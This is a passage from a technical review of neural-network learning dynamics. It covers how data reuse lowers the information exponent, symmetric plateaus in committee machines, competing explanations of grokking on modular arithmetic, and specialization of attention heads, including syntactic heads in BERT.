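The first step creates no overlap. Its push toward B is proportional to ⟨τy⟩, where y = B·ξ, and this average is zero for τ = He₃(y). But it shifts the unit's inner product with each example from x to about x + cτg′(x), plus noise from the other examples, where c is proportional to the learning rate. In the second step, the push toward B is proportional to

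⟨τ g′(x + cτg′(x)) y⟩.

Expanding this in powers of c gives terms that contain ⟨τy⟩, ⟨τ²y⟩, ⟨τ³y⟩ and so on. For He₃ the first two averages are zero, but the third is 324, because the cube of He₃(y) has a linear part. The second step therefore acts as if the labels had been cubed, which lowers the information exponent from three to one.

He₄ stays hard to learn because every power of its label is the same for y and −y, so the average of that power times y is always zero. Dandi and colleagues proved that training cannot find such a direction in any fixed number of steps on a batch whose size is proportional to N.

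### The generative exponent

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest positive degree k for which knowing the label changes the expected value of the Hermite polynomial Heₖ(y).

For He₃, a label of 10 is only possible if y is about 2.6. Large labels therefore determine y, so the generative exponent is one even though the labels as a whole are uncorrelated with y. For He₄, a label of 10 means that y² is 7. This gives the size of y but not its sign, so the exponent is two. In general, a polynomial's exponent is two if the polynomial is even and one otherwise.

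*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studies an algorithm that uses each example twice in a row. The algorithm takes a small trial step, computes the gradient on the same example at the resulting weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The table compares it with one-pass SGD. The last two columns leave out constants.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples with one use each | Examples with two uses each | The same for 1,000 inputs |
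|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He₃ | 3 | 1 | N² | N | 1,000,000 and 1,000 |
| He₄ | 4 | 2 | N³ | N log N | 1,000,000,000 and 7,000 |

The simulations followed these scalings. For He₄, the proof gives a slightly weaker scaling, N log² N. It also covers only half of all random starts for a single unit, but in a network with several units, at least one is very likely to succeed. The result is consistent with Dandi and colleagues' negative result for He₄ because the number of steps here grows with N.

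Ordinary training returns to an example only after a whole epoch (one pass through the dataset). Arnaboldi and colleagues expect repetition to have the same effect there, provided the examples in between are nearly uncorrelated with the repeated one and do not undo the change it made to the weights. Real datasets also contain near-duplicates, so even a single pass may reuse some data.

Tsiolis proved that the generative exponent applies only if the first of the two steps is large enough. For He₃, the cubed label adds to the push toward B in proportion to η², where η is the first step's learning rate. The ordinary gradient at a random start is of order 1/N, so, ignoring constants, the cubed label matters only if η is above about 1/√N, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs.

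Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, uses every example in a fixed dataset throughout training, yet its best known guarantees still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues expect it to build up the same traces, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

Training can also transform the labels without reusing data. Tsiolis found that updating the output weights with a large learning rate, just before updating the first layer, makes the squared label appear in the first layer's gradient. The square of He₃ has a quadratic part, so the direction of a He₃ target can be learned with almost N examples.

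### Targets that stay hard

Some functions have a generative exponent above two. For y² exp(−y²), both exponents are four. Damian and colleagues showed that when the generative exponent k is above two, two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about N^(k/2) examples, and they gave an algorithm that needs only about that many. An exhaustive search would need only about N. For this function with N = 1,000 inputs, the efficient algorithms would need about a million examples and an exhaustive search about a thousand.

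Such functions are mostly artificial. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues note in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) that they depend on exact cancellations, so a small change to the target often makes it easy. The main exception is parity, for example the sign of y₁y₂y₃. Arnaboldi and colleagues showed that this target stays hard when each example is used twice, whereas the product y₁y₂y₃ takes only about N log N examples. The product is easier because its size carries information about the size of each factor, which is lost when only the sign is kept.

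When a label has only two possible values, every transformation of it is a linear function of it, so the generative and information exponents are equal. In a task with two classes, reusing data should therefore not shorten the search by transforming the labels.

Hard targets can still become easy to learn when combined with others, as in a staircase. For He₄(y₁) + sign(y₁y₂y₃), Arnaboldi and colleagues' algorithm found y₁ after about N log N steps and the other two directions after about N log N more. Once the student has learned y₁, it has to find a product of two variables instead of three. One-pass SGD cannot learn the target this way, because He₄ is itself hard to learn when each sample is used only once.

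### Why the symmetric plateau remains

Reusing data can remove the search for a direction, but it does not remove the committee machine's symmetric plateau. With two teacher units, the target is even in u₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2, so every function of the label is also even in u₂, and no transformation of the label produces a linear part in u₂. In Dandi and colleagues' simulations, gradient descent found only the shared direction B₁ + B₂, with or without reuse.

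The leap therefore stays at two. If the dataset is large enough, the student can reuse examples on the plateau instead of drawing new ones. But the number of passes it needs still grows with N, even with the best known algorithms.

Specialization is therefore a more plausible cause of plateaus than a search for a direction in networks that reuse data. A long search would require a parity-like target, a two-valued label or very small steps, while a symmetric plateau requires only that the units start out alike and the target treats them alike.

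Specialization also requires a minimum number of examples. Defilippis and colleagues calculated this minimum for a teacher with K units, where K is large but much smaller than N. The best possible student needs a number of examples proportional to KN. Efficient algorithms need no more than this if the activation has a quadratic part, as ReLU does, but otherwise they generally need more. For even activations, they need a number proportional to K^β N, where β is the lowest power of the activation that correlates with x² − 1.

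The noise sensitivity exponent β is two for most activations without a quadratic part. With 100 such units, an efficient algorithm would need about 10,000N examples instead of 100N, ignoring constants, because the units not yet learned act like noise on the labels. This threshold applies even to efficient algorithms that use the whole dataset at every step, so extra passes do not lower it.

### Learning and overfitting over many passes

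When data is repeated, the student's response to an example depends on earlier training steps that used it. A theory of repeated data must therefore account for the history of training as well as the current overlaps. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials, does this by tracking how the weights at one time relate to the weights at earlier times.

*High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proved such a description for ordinary SGD over a fixed number of epochs, when the number of examples is proportional to N. SGD picks examples at random, so it uses some several times in an epoch and others not at all. This randomness persists as N goes to infinity and can lead SGD to different solutions than gradient flow, some of which generalize differently.

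Their equations reduce to the older gradient flow equations as the learning rate shrinks, and to Saad and Solla's overlap equations when there are many more examples than inputs. The one-pass theory can therefore describe a run that repeats its data, if the dataset is large enough. When the number of examples is proportional to N, the generative exponent determines which directions the student can start to learn.

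Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed training for longer. They trained both layers of a network with K hidden units by gradient flow on noisy labels that depend on a single direction. In their main example, the dataset had 0.3 examples per first-layer weight, so the network could fit the noise. Training had three stages:

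1. **Learning.** In a time that does not depend on K, the units align with the target direction. The errors on training and new data fall together.
2. **Slow fitting.** The training error keeps falling slowly, while the error on new data stays about the same.
3. **Overfitting.** After a time proportional to K, the output weights become large and the training error goes to zero. The units lose their alignment with the target direction, and the error on new data rises.

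At a fixed ratio of examples to weights, a wider network starts to overfit later. The order of the stages depends on the output weights starting small. If they start at a size of about √K, the network skips some or all of the first stage and generalizes poorly.

The calculation replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions, but it closely matched SGD on actual networks with 200 inputs. Montanari and Urbani also proved, without this approximation, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below K^(1/4). The proof confirms that overfitting comes late in wide networks, but not that the time it takes is proportional to K.

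These stages do not include specialization, because the target has only one direction and the units have no different directions to specialize in. Montanari and Urbani expect similar behavior with several directions but note that the analysis would have to cover times that grow with log N. If they are right, then in a sufficiently wide network a symmetric plateau of that length would end before overfitting begins. In a narrower network, the student could fit its training data while still on the plateau, which is one way grokking could arise.

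### Repetition and sparse attention

Repetition can also shorten plateaus in transformers, although by a different mechanism. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attention layer learns to focus on a few relevant tokens. In its simplest task, the model receives T random tokens, each a list of d numbers. The answer is a fixed linear function of the last token, so the model has to learn both this function and which token to attend to.

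At first, the layer attends equally to all T tokens, so the relevant one contributes only 1/T of the total. The model therefore learns the linear function slowly, and the attention gets almost no signal until that function has been learned. Learning in each then speeds up learning in the other, and the loss drops abruptly. The plateau's length is proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor. This simplified model has a single attention pattern and no interchangeable units, so its drop is not specialization.

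Zucchet and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition. In the first, the relevant token appears B times in the same input, which makes the plateau B times shorter. In the second, the relevant token is the same special token in a fraction p of all inputs, which shortens the plateau by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), or 1.8 for d = 64 and p = 0.2. The model quickly learns the right answer for the special token, which increases its attention to the relevant position and helps it learn the rest. This resembles the effect of uneven input variance, since the repeated token adds variance in one direction.

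They also trained standard transformers on a recall task, where the input lists pairs of tokens and the model has to complete a pair it has already seen. Repetition within an input made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across inputs up to twice as soon, even on test data without repetition. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as answering with the most frequent token. In some of these runs, accuracy on normal data began to rise only late in training.

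In all these experiments, some tokens were more frequent than others, but the model did not make extra passes over a fixed dataset. The results are therefore not evidence that transformers transform labels through hidden progress. An experiment by Charton and Kempe, which Zucchet and colleagues cite, comes closer to such evidence. Transformers learned certain arithmetic tasks much faster when a subset of the examples appeared more often than the rest. Hidden progress could explain this result, but so could the uneven frequencies.

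### How often real training repeats data

Language models have mostly been pretrained in close to a single pass over the data, but this is changing as new text becomes scarce. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a shift from avoiding repetition to asking how best to use it. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at about four epochs, but Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

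The benefit of repeating data depends on the size of the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) measures how many new examples a single pass would need to match several epochs on the same data. In its theory for linear regression and its experiments with language models, larger datasets could be repeated for more epochs before the benefit leveled off.

Image classifiers and the networks in grokking experiments usually reuse their data many times, so they can memorize it. But the number of epochs alone does not show which theory applies. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), networks that predict the forces between atoms trained for 100 epochs. They overfitted when every epoch repeated the same examples, and their error stopped following the power law seen in one-pass training. Altering the examples in each epoch (data augmentation) restored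 that power law.

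## Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the long delay that can occur between fitting the training data and performing well on new data.

### The original experiments

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with 97 hours, 60 + 50 = 13. The addition table has 97², or 9,409, entries. Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of this table and tested them on the rest, then did the same for eleven other operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no information about order or size.

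Their best-known run used modular division, which becomes modular subtraction if one sets zero aside and renames the symbols. The network trained on half of the division table and reached near-perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become perfect. The loss on the other half rose until about step 100,000, then began to fall.

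The delay before generalization depends strongly on the amount of training data. For another operation, combining permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table took 40 to 50 percent longer to generalize for every percentage point of data removed. With large training sets, accuracy on training and held-out data rose together.

It also depends on the training method. The million-step run used no weight decay. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, used strong weight decay to train a two-layer network on half the addition table modulo 97, and all 30 runs reached 99 percent test accuracy within 182 passes over the data.

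Researchers have since worked out what such networks compute. The network represents each number a as the angle 2πka/p, where p is the size of the clock and k is a whole-number frequency. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which equals one only for the right answer. With a single frequency and p = 97, the runner-up still scores 0.998. Each frequency has different runners-up, so adding several frequencies widens the gap.

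He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU hidden units on addition modulo 23. Each unit's weights settled into a cosine of one frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. The trained network therefore contained specialized units. For specialization to explain grokking, the units would also have to leave an undifferentiated state when the test error falls.

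### Why the one-pass theory has no delay

Grokking requires a gap between training and test error, which one-pass training cannot produce. A long symmetric plateau is not grokking, because the student's training error is also high.

A theory of grokking must include a fixed training set that the student can fit without learning the rule. Theories of repeated data allow this, but none yet describes a student going from memorization through specialization to good performance on new data. The explanations below change the model in other ways.

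### A first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, keep the teacher-student setting but analyze the equilibrium that training reaches rather than the course of training. Their first teacher is He₁(y) − 0.3 He₃(y), which has a linear and a cubic part and depends on the input ξ only through y = B·ξ, its component along one direction B. The student has sigmoidal units and trainable output weights. It trains on a fixed dataset with weight decay and added noise until the distribution of its weights stops changing.

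The adaptive-kernel method treats the hidden units as independent draws from one distribution. This distribution and the whole network's remaining error depend on each other, so the method solves for both together. The result depends on a single order parameter, the overlap Φ = J·B between a unit's weight vector and the teacher's. The probability of an overlap is proportional to exp(−N S(Φ)), so when the input dimension N is large, almost all units have an overlap at the lowest minimum of S.

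At first the only such minimum is at Φ = 0. Two more, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become equally low when

u = P²σₐ²/(σ⁴NK)

reaches about 30.2. Here P is the number of examples, K the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise, and σₐ²/K the variance of the output weights without data. The transition is first-order because the new minima appear far from the old one, so a unit that changes state has to jump.

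Over a range of u, only some of the units jump into alignment with the teacher. Each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error, which makes aligning less advantageous. This feedback keeps the minima equally low throughout the range, so one network contains both aligned and unaligned units. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to droplets in condensing vapor. With still more data or less noise, all units align.

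The theory was tested in simulations with 700 units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. For these values, u = 30.2 corresponds to a noise strength of 0.18, and the simulated networks began to learn the cubic part at that strength. The transition sharpened as the model was scaled up. A network with fixed random features would need about half a million examples to learn the same cubic part.

In their second model, which learns modular addition, the strength of each frequency in a unit's weights replaces the overlap. The transition is again first-order. For modulus 401, the remaining error falls by 30 percent across the mixed phase. However, the theory treats the frequencies as independent, so it includes no mechanism that makes a unit settle on only one.

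Units differentiate at this transition, at least in the mixed phase. The distinctive prediction is that their overlaps form separate peaks with almost nothing between them. Researchers can check this by plotting the overlaps of all units in one network.

The theory does not model the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. It replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error, and its modular-addition network trains on the whole addition table. In simulations with finite datasets, the same features appeared along with this gap. A first-order transition could cause a delay, because a network can stay in its old state after a better one exists. Grokking would also require the network to escape that state during training, and the theory, which describes a statistical transition, does not calculate how long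 this takes.

### Does grokking sharpen with size?

A real phase transition should become sharper as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in transformers that learned modular addition, with the modulus as the system size. They varied the fraction of the addition table used for training and measured how strongly the network's internal representation concentrated in its five leading directions.

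The change sharpened with size. A statistic comparing runs from 50 random seeds gave a curve for each size, and the curves crossed near the same training fraction, about 0.39 in a first set of experiments and 0.42 in a second, which used clocks up to 397. Fluctuations between seeds kept growing with size, which counts against a gradual change.

Whether the transition is first-order remains open. The largest clocks showed one sign of it, but the values from different seeds formed a single peak instead of two. All runs also stopped at 40,000 steps. Networks with less data take much longer to generalize, so a longer limit might move the boundary, whereas a purely statistical threshold should not depend on training time.

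Other studies look for scaling in time. Chen and colleagues used the total squared weight as the order parameter and training time as an inverse temperature. Their two methods of calculating critical exponents agreed within 10 percent. Their main experiments used one width and one clock size, so this does not show that the change sharpens in larger networks. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) found that an effective dimension of the gradients rose gradually from 0.90 to 1.20 across grokking, and *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reported similar scaling in both kinds of network. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) tested three model sizes and three strengths of weight decay, too few for a full test. None of these quantities measures whether individual units have differentiated.

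### Delays without hidden units

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) found a long delay in a model that cannot specialize. The student and teacher are both linear functions of Gaussian inputs, and the student trains by gradient descent on a fixed dataset. A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance of 0.001.

The delay arises because a finite sample has uneven variance even when the underlying distribution does not. With 1,000 inputs and 1,111 examples, the variance ν of the training data ranges from about 0.003 in some directions to 3.8 in others. The student's squared error along a direction shrinks as exp(−4ηνt), where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. Averaged over directions, the two losses are

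training loss = ⟨ν exp(−4ηνt)⟩, test loss = ⟨exp(−4ηνt)⟩.

Directions with small ν are the slowest to learn. They have little weight in the training loss but full weight in the test loss. For η = 0.01, these formulas give the following losses over training, both starting at one.

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.25 | 13% | 5% |
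| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

Test accuracy reaches 95 percent about 20,500 steps after training accuracy does. But the test loss falls throughout, and by step 2,400 it has fallen by 98 percent. Accuracy rises late only because a prediction counts as correct once its error is within a set tolerance, and the steadily shrinking error takes that long to reach it. With a tolerance of 0.1, the delay in the same run would be about 2,000 steps.

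This explanation differs from the others in the loss curve it predicts. In the linear model the test loss can only fall, whereas in Power and colleagues' division run it kept rising long after the network had fitted its training data. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism is not a general theory of grokking. They found that the delay in modular addition grows in a similar way as the training set shrinks, but call this result preliminary.

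*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) also leaves out hidden units. It assumes that earlier layers have already separated two classes and studies only the final linear classifier. In its simplest model, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie above 1, negative examples lie below −1, and the classifier learns a boundary between them.

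Suppose the boundary starts at 21 and decays exponentially toward 0.7, and the smallest positive training example is at 6. The training error vanishes when the boundary passes 6, at time 1.3. The classifier still misclassifies the 99 percent of new positive examples that lie between 1 and 6. The test error vanishes at time 4.2, when the boundary passes 1.

Just before that moment, the test error is proportional to the remaining time. If the classes are instead D-dimensional balls, the error is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power (D + 1)/2. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition with a critical exponent. The exponent comes from the shape of the data's edge, and no part of the classifier specializes. The example also depends on an unusual training set with no positive examples near the boundary, and grokking does not occur with typical samples from these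 models.

In both models, the delay occurs with fixed features. Freezing a network's hidden layers once it has fitted its training data would therefore test both models at once. If test accuracy still rises later, the hidden units did not need to change further.

### From fixed to changing features

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking in a committee machine with fixed output weights and an activation that has a linear and a small quadratic part. The network learns the purely quadratic target ½(B·ξ)² by plain gradient descent on a fixed Gaussian dataset, without weight decay.

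The explanation depends on the difference between lazy and rich training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the hidden features keep their random initial form, and the network acts like a linear model built on those features. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. For N-dimensional inputs, a lazy network needs about N² examples to learn a quadratic target, while a rich one needs about N, up to a logarithmic factor.

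Grokking occurs between these two numbers. The network first fits its training labels with its fixed features, which favor linear functions. The target has no linear part, so the test loss rises. Later the weight vectors turn toward B, and the test loss falls.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant and dividing the learning rate by the square of that constant. This leaves the early speed of learning unchanged, but a larger constant makes training lazier. The delay grew with the constant and disappeared when the constant was small. They found the same pattern on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. In Levi and colleagues' linear model, the same change would have no effect, because there are no features to alter.

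The units in this committee machine do not specialize. The quadratic target depends on one direction, B, and every weight vector in a student that matches it points along B or directly away from it, so units that began in random directions become more alike. The test loss drops late because lazy training delays the search for this direction. Grokking also appeared with targets that depend on several directions, where specialization would be possible.

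The transformer fits the explanation less well. With weight decay, it stopped behaving like a linear model early in training but still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalization.

### The role of weight decay

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to the overall size of the weights. The training loss plotted against this size typically looks like an L, and the test loss like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data while doing badly on new data, and it generalizes once weight decay has shrunk the weights into the right range. Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, text and molecules by changing the size of the starting weights. In a related theory by Varma and colleagues, a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. The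 generalizing circuit produces the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it.

Neither explanation requires units to differentiate, and researchers can test both by training without weight decay. Power and colleagues had already done this in their million-step run. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew, so grokking does not require weights to shrink.

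Weight decay can still set the length of the delay. In Kumar and colleagues' transformer, raising weight decay fivefold removed the delay, and making the network lazier restored it. They suggest that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that quickly approaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly toward the rich one through solutions that all fit the training data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), however, describes the causal link between the size of the weights and delayed generalization as unclear.

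### How units acquire their frequencies

He and colleagues followed individual units through grokking. They used 75 percent of the addition table for a clock of 23, with weight decay, and found three stages:

1. **Memorization.** By about step 1,000, the network fits its training data. All frequencies in each unit grow, but at different rates.
2. **First generalization stage.** In each unit, the leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The test loss drops sharply, although the weights as a whole are still growing.
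3. **Final stage.** From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 percent.

The units thus become more distinct while the test loss falls, as specialization theory would predict. But the competition begins during memorization, and it is among the frequencies inside each unit. For small starting weights and a quadratic activation, He and colleagues proved that the frequency that comes to dominate a unit is the one that starts out strongest and whose phases in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights match best. A frequency grows faster as it gets stronger, so a small early lead is enough for it to dominate, as also happens among the heads of linear attention.

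In the committee machine, the units first become alike and then specialize to different teacher units, whereas here they evolve independently while their weights are small. With 512 units and 11 frequencies, an average of 47 units share each frequency, so chance alone is enough to cover every frequency. The network also develops the same frequencies when it trains on the whole table, where there is no test set and no delay. Distinct frequencies explain how the network generalizes. The delay comes from memorization and the slow removal of competing frequencies.

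The theory of how networks select frequencies is still incomplete. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed that a single unit trained on modular addition need not settle on one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) uses the statistics of the training data to derive how frequencies are selected, whereas earlier theories assumed that frequencies were the right description. The number of frequencies also depends on the learning rule, since one rule in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) produced a network that relied on more frequencies than the reference network.

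A direct test would be to repeat a training run with one unit's starting weights unchanged and all the others redrawn. If the unit learns the same frequency again, its own starting weights determined that frequency. If the frequency depends on the other units, then interactions between units determine how the frequencies are divided among them, which would be much closer to specialization in the committee machine.

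## Loss plateaus and attention heads in transformers

Specialization theory is more promising for attention heads than for the hidden units that learn modular addition, because theorists have solved a model in which heads behave much like the committee machine's units.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and uses attention to pass information between positions. An attention head gives every token a score, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the tokens. A layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs. Heads in the same layer have the same permutation symmetry as hidden units.

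### A task that needs different heads

In the task that Sagitova and colleagues study, each input contains L tokens, each a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal, and the network has to return that token. The signal is a sum of a few fixed directions, called features, whose strengths vary from input to input. Each attention head has one trainable vector and scores a token by its inner product with this vector. The network averages the outputs of all heads with equal weight, just as the committee machine adds up the outputs of its units.

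In the simplest version, one feature is constant and a second changes sign at random. The constant feature is useful to every head, so all heads align with it first. A head that also aligns with the second feature finds the token more easily when the sign is positive but tends to miss it when the sign is negative. Two heads that point in opposite directions along the second feature can cover both cases. The heads therefore stall while they are still alike and separate only after a time proportional to log D. The constant feature corresponds to the sum of the teacher vectors in the committee machine, and the second feature to their difference.

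If every feature has a random strength with mean zero, there is no easy direction to learn first, and training starts near a saddle at zero weights. Take one feature whose strength has variance ν, and let mₕ be the overlap of head h with it. For small overlaps, half the squared error is approximately

ε = ½(1 − 1/L) − (1/(2L))(1 − 1/L) [ν(1 − 2/L)M − (1 + ν/L)m̄²],

where m̄ is the average of the mₕ and M is the average of their squares. The term with M rewards heads for aligning with the feature in either direction, and the term with m̄ penalizes them for all choosing the same one. The error therefore falls fastest when the heads split evenly between the two directions. With H heads, their overlaps then grow exponentially at the rate

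C = ν(1 − 1/L)(1 − 2/L)/(LH).

Since this rate is proportional to ν, the heads learn the feature with the largest variance first. In numerical solutions of the training equations, they learned the others in order of decreasing variance, with a plateau before each one. They learned features of equal variance together.

A specialized head can learn a combination of features rather than a single one. With two features and four heads, each head learned a different combination, with signs ++, +−, −+ and −−. In a version of the task with handwritten digits, every head mixed several digits. Heads learned separate features or digits only when Sagitova and colleagues replaced softmax with a version that normalizes the attention weights across all heads together. A search for one head per feature could therefore miss specialization in an ordinary transformer.

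### Three phases in the amount of data

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, studied the same task with a fixed dataset. They calculated which weights minimize the training error plus a weight decay penalty of strength λ, for α training inputs per dimension. For two heads and a flipping feature, they found three phases:

- **Symmetric.** The heads are identical and use only the constant feature.
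- **Different but unspecialized.** The heads have different weights, but neither has learned the flipping feature.
- **Specialized.** The heads align with the flipping feature in opposite directions.

With enough weight decay, the heads go directly from the symmetric to the specialized phase as α increases, in a continuous transition. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which is unproven for this problem, but in simulations with 2,000 dimensions, training from random weights reached the predicted solutions on both sides of the threshold. In this model, the amount of data determines whether ordinary training finds specialized heads, whereas training of wide committee machines can stall even with enough data.

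The middle phase appears only when weight decay is weak. In this phase, the heads differ because they fit chance patterns in the training set, much like the memorizing solutions of narrow committee machines. This delays specialization, so the heads need the least data to specialize at an intermediate strength of weight decay.

When feature strengths are random with mean zero, the heads learn the features one after another, from strongest to weakest, as the amount of data grows. In an example with four heads and two features whose strengths have variances 5 and 4, the heads learn the stronger feature at one threshold and the weaker feature at a higher one. Before the first threshold, adding data initially increases the test error because the heads fit noise. The strong-to-weak order is a property of the best solution on each dataset, so it does not depend on how training finds that solution.

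Catteau and colleagues found a similar cascade in transformers that predict the next token of an artificial sequence. The correct prediction depended on three groups of earlier positions. Transformers trained on larger fixed datasets used more of these groups, starting with the most important one.

### One curvature for data and time

The rate C also links the transition in the amount of data to the escape during training. In one-pass training without weight decay, the escape time has the same logarithmic form as in the committee machine. If η sets the size of the starting weights and τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, the heads specialize at about

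τ = log(√D/η)/C.

On a fixed dataset, the data push the heads' overlaps with the strongest feature away from zero with strength αC, while weight decay pulls them back with strength λ. Zero stops being a minimum when these are equal, at

α = λ/C.

Both transitions occur at 1/C when time is divided by log(√D/η) and the amount of data is divided by λ. Here C is the curvature of the average error at zero weights, in the direction in which that error falls fastest.

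Catteau and colleagues checked this with two heads, five tokens and one feature of variance 8, for which 1/C is about 2.6. With D = 5,000, η = 0.001 and λ = 3, the formulas predict specialization at a training time of 29 and at 7.8 inputs per dimension. The simulated transitions occurred close to these values.

The exact relation holds only when the dimension goes to infinity first, the starting weights then go to zero, and training follows the average error in very small steps. On the fixed dataset, α and λ must also both be large, with a constant ratio. The derivation covers only the first feature learned and requires zero weights to be a saddle. With ordinary weight decay and noisy training, Catteau and colleagues expect the same mechanism but different values.

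They suggest that sudden drops during training may reflect underlying statistical transitions. But their relation does not show that heads on a plateau lack data. In the example, the threshold of 7.8 inputs per dimension is the amount of data needed to overcome weight decay. Their formula for the best possible estimator gives a threshold of 1/ν², or about 0.016, which is about 500 times lower. Training also uses such small steps that the network processes far more than D inputs before it escapes the plateau. The two transitions share an unstable direction, but the drop in training is a dynamical escape.

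### Syntactic heads in BERT

BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in masked words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked how these heads develop in BERT-Base, a standard version of the model. For each word in a test sentence, they found the word a head attends to most and checked whether the two are grammatically linked. The attachment score is the share of these pairs that are linked.

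In all three runs, the attachment score jumped at the start of a steep drop in the loss. It then leveled off while the loss continued to fall, and the model's ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences improved soon afterward. This order fits specialization, since the heads changed before or together with the loss.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the syntactic heads matter by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

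| Syntactic attention | Loss | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The penalty prevented the jump in the attachment score and worsened the models' grammar, so syntactic attention is more than a side effect of training. But the penalized models' loss also dropped abruptly, at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues infer that a different strategy competes with syntactic attention. This may be why a brief penalty at the start helped slightly, although the advantage faded with longer training.

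The added term changes which words the heads attend to, not how much the heads differ from one another. The results therefore support a causal role for syntactic attention but do not show whether it arises from a symmetric state, in which the heads are alike before the drop.

Catteau and colleagues repeated the measurement with different amounts of data. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers with eight heads each, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences, with five random seeds per size. They masked the same words on every pass, so repeated passes added no new examples. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 43 passes through the largest dataset. They evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

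The attachment score rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the validation loss also changed abruptly. Near this range, the scores varied more between seeds, as expected near a continuous transition. On small datasets, models overfitted before syntactic heads appeared, while on larger ones the heads emerged abruptly during training as the loss dropped.

This is the closest match so far between the theory and a language model, but it does not establish a phase transition. All the models are the same size, and a finite network cannot have a true kink in its error. The theory also describes networks that have converged to the minimum of a fixed objective, which these models had not done because they were stopped at their best checkpoint.

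The early stopping also makes the critical dataset size depend on the learning rate, which a purely statistical threshold would not do. Catteau and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with explicit regularization and training to convergence. If different training methods then gave the same critical size, the statistical explanation would be much stronger.

Two other details limit the comparison. The four most frequent grammatical relations appeared at about the same dataset size, so there was no visible cascade from strong to weak features. The attachment score also depends only on the best head, so it could rise because heads differentiate or because one head learns grammar while the others don't change.

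### Copy heads and induction heads

Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the input. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". The usual mechanism needs two layers. A copy head in the first layer passes information about each token to the next position, and the induction head uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier match. Heads in different layers are not interchangeable, so they can take on these different roles without breaking a permutation symmetry.

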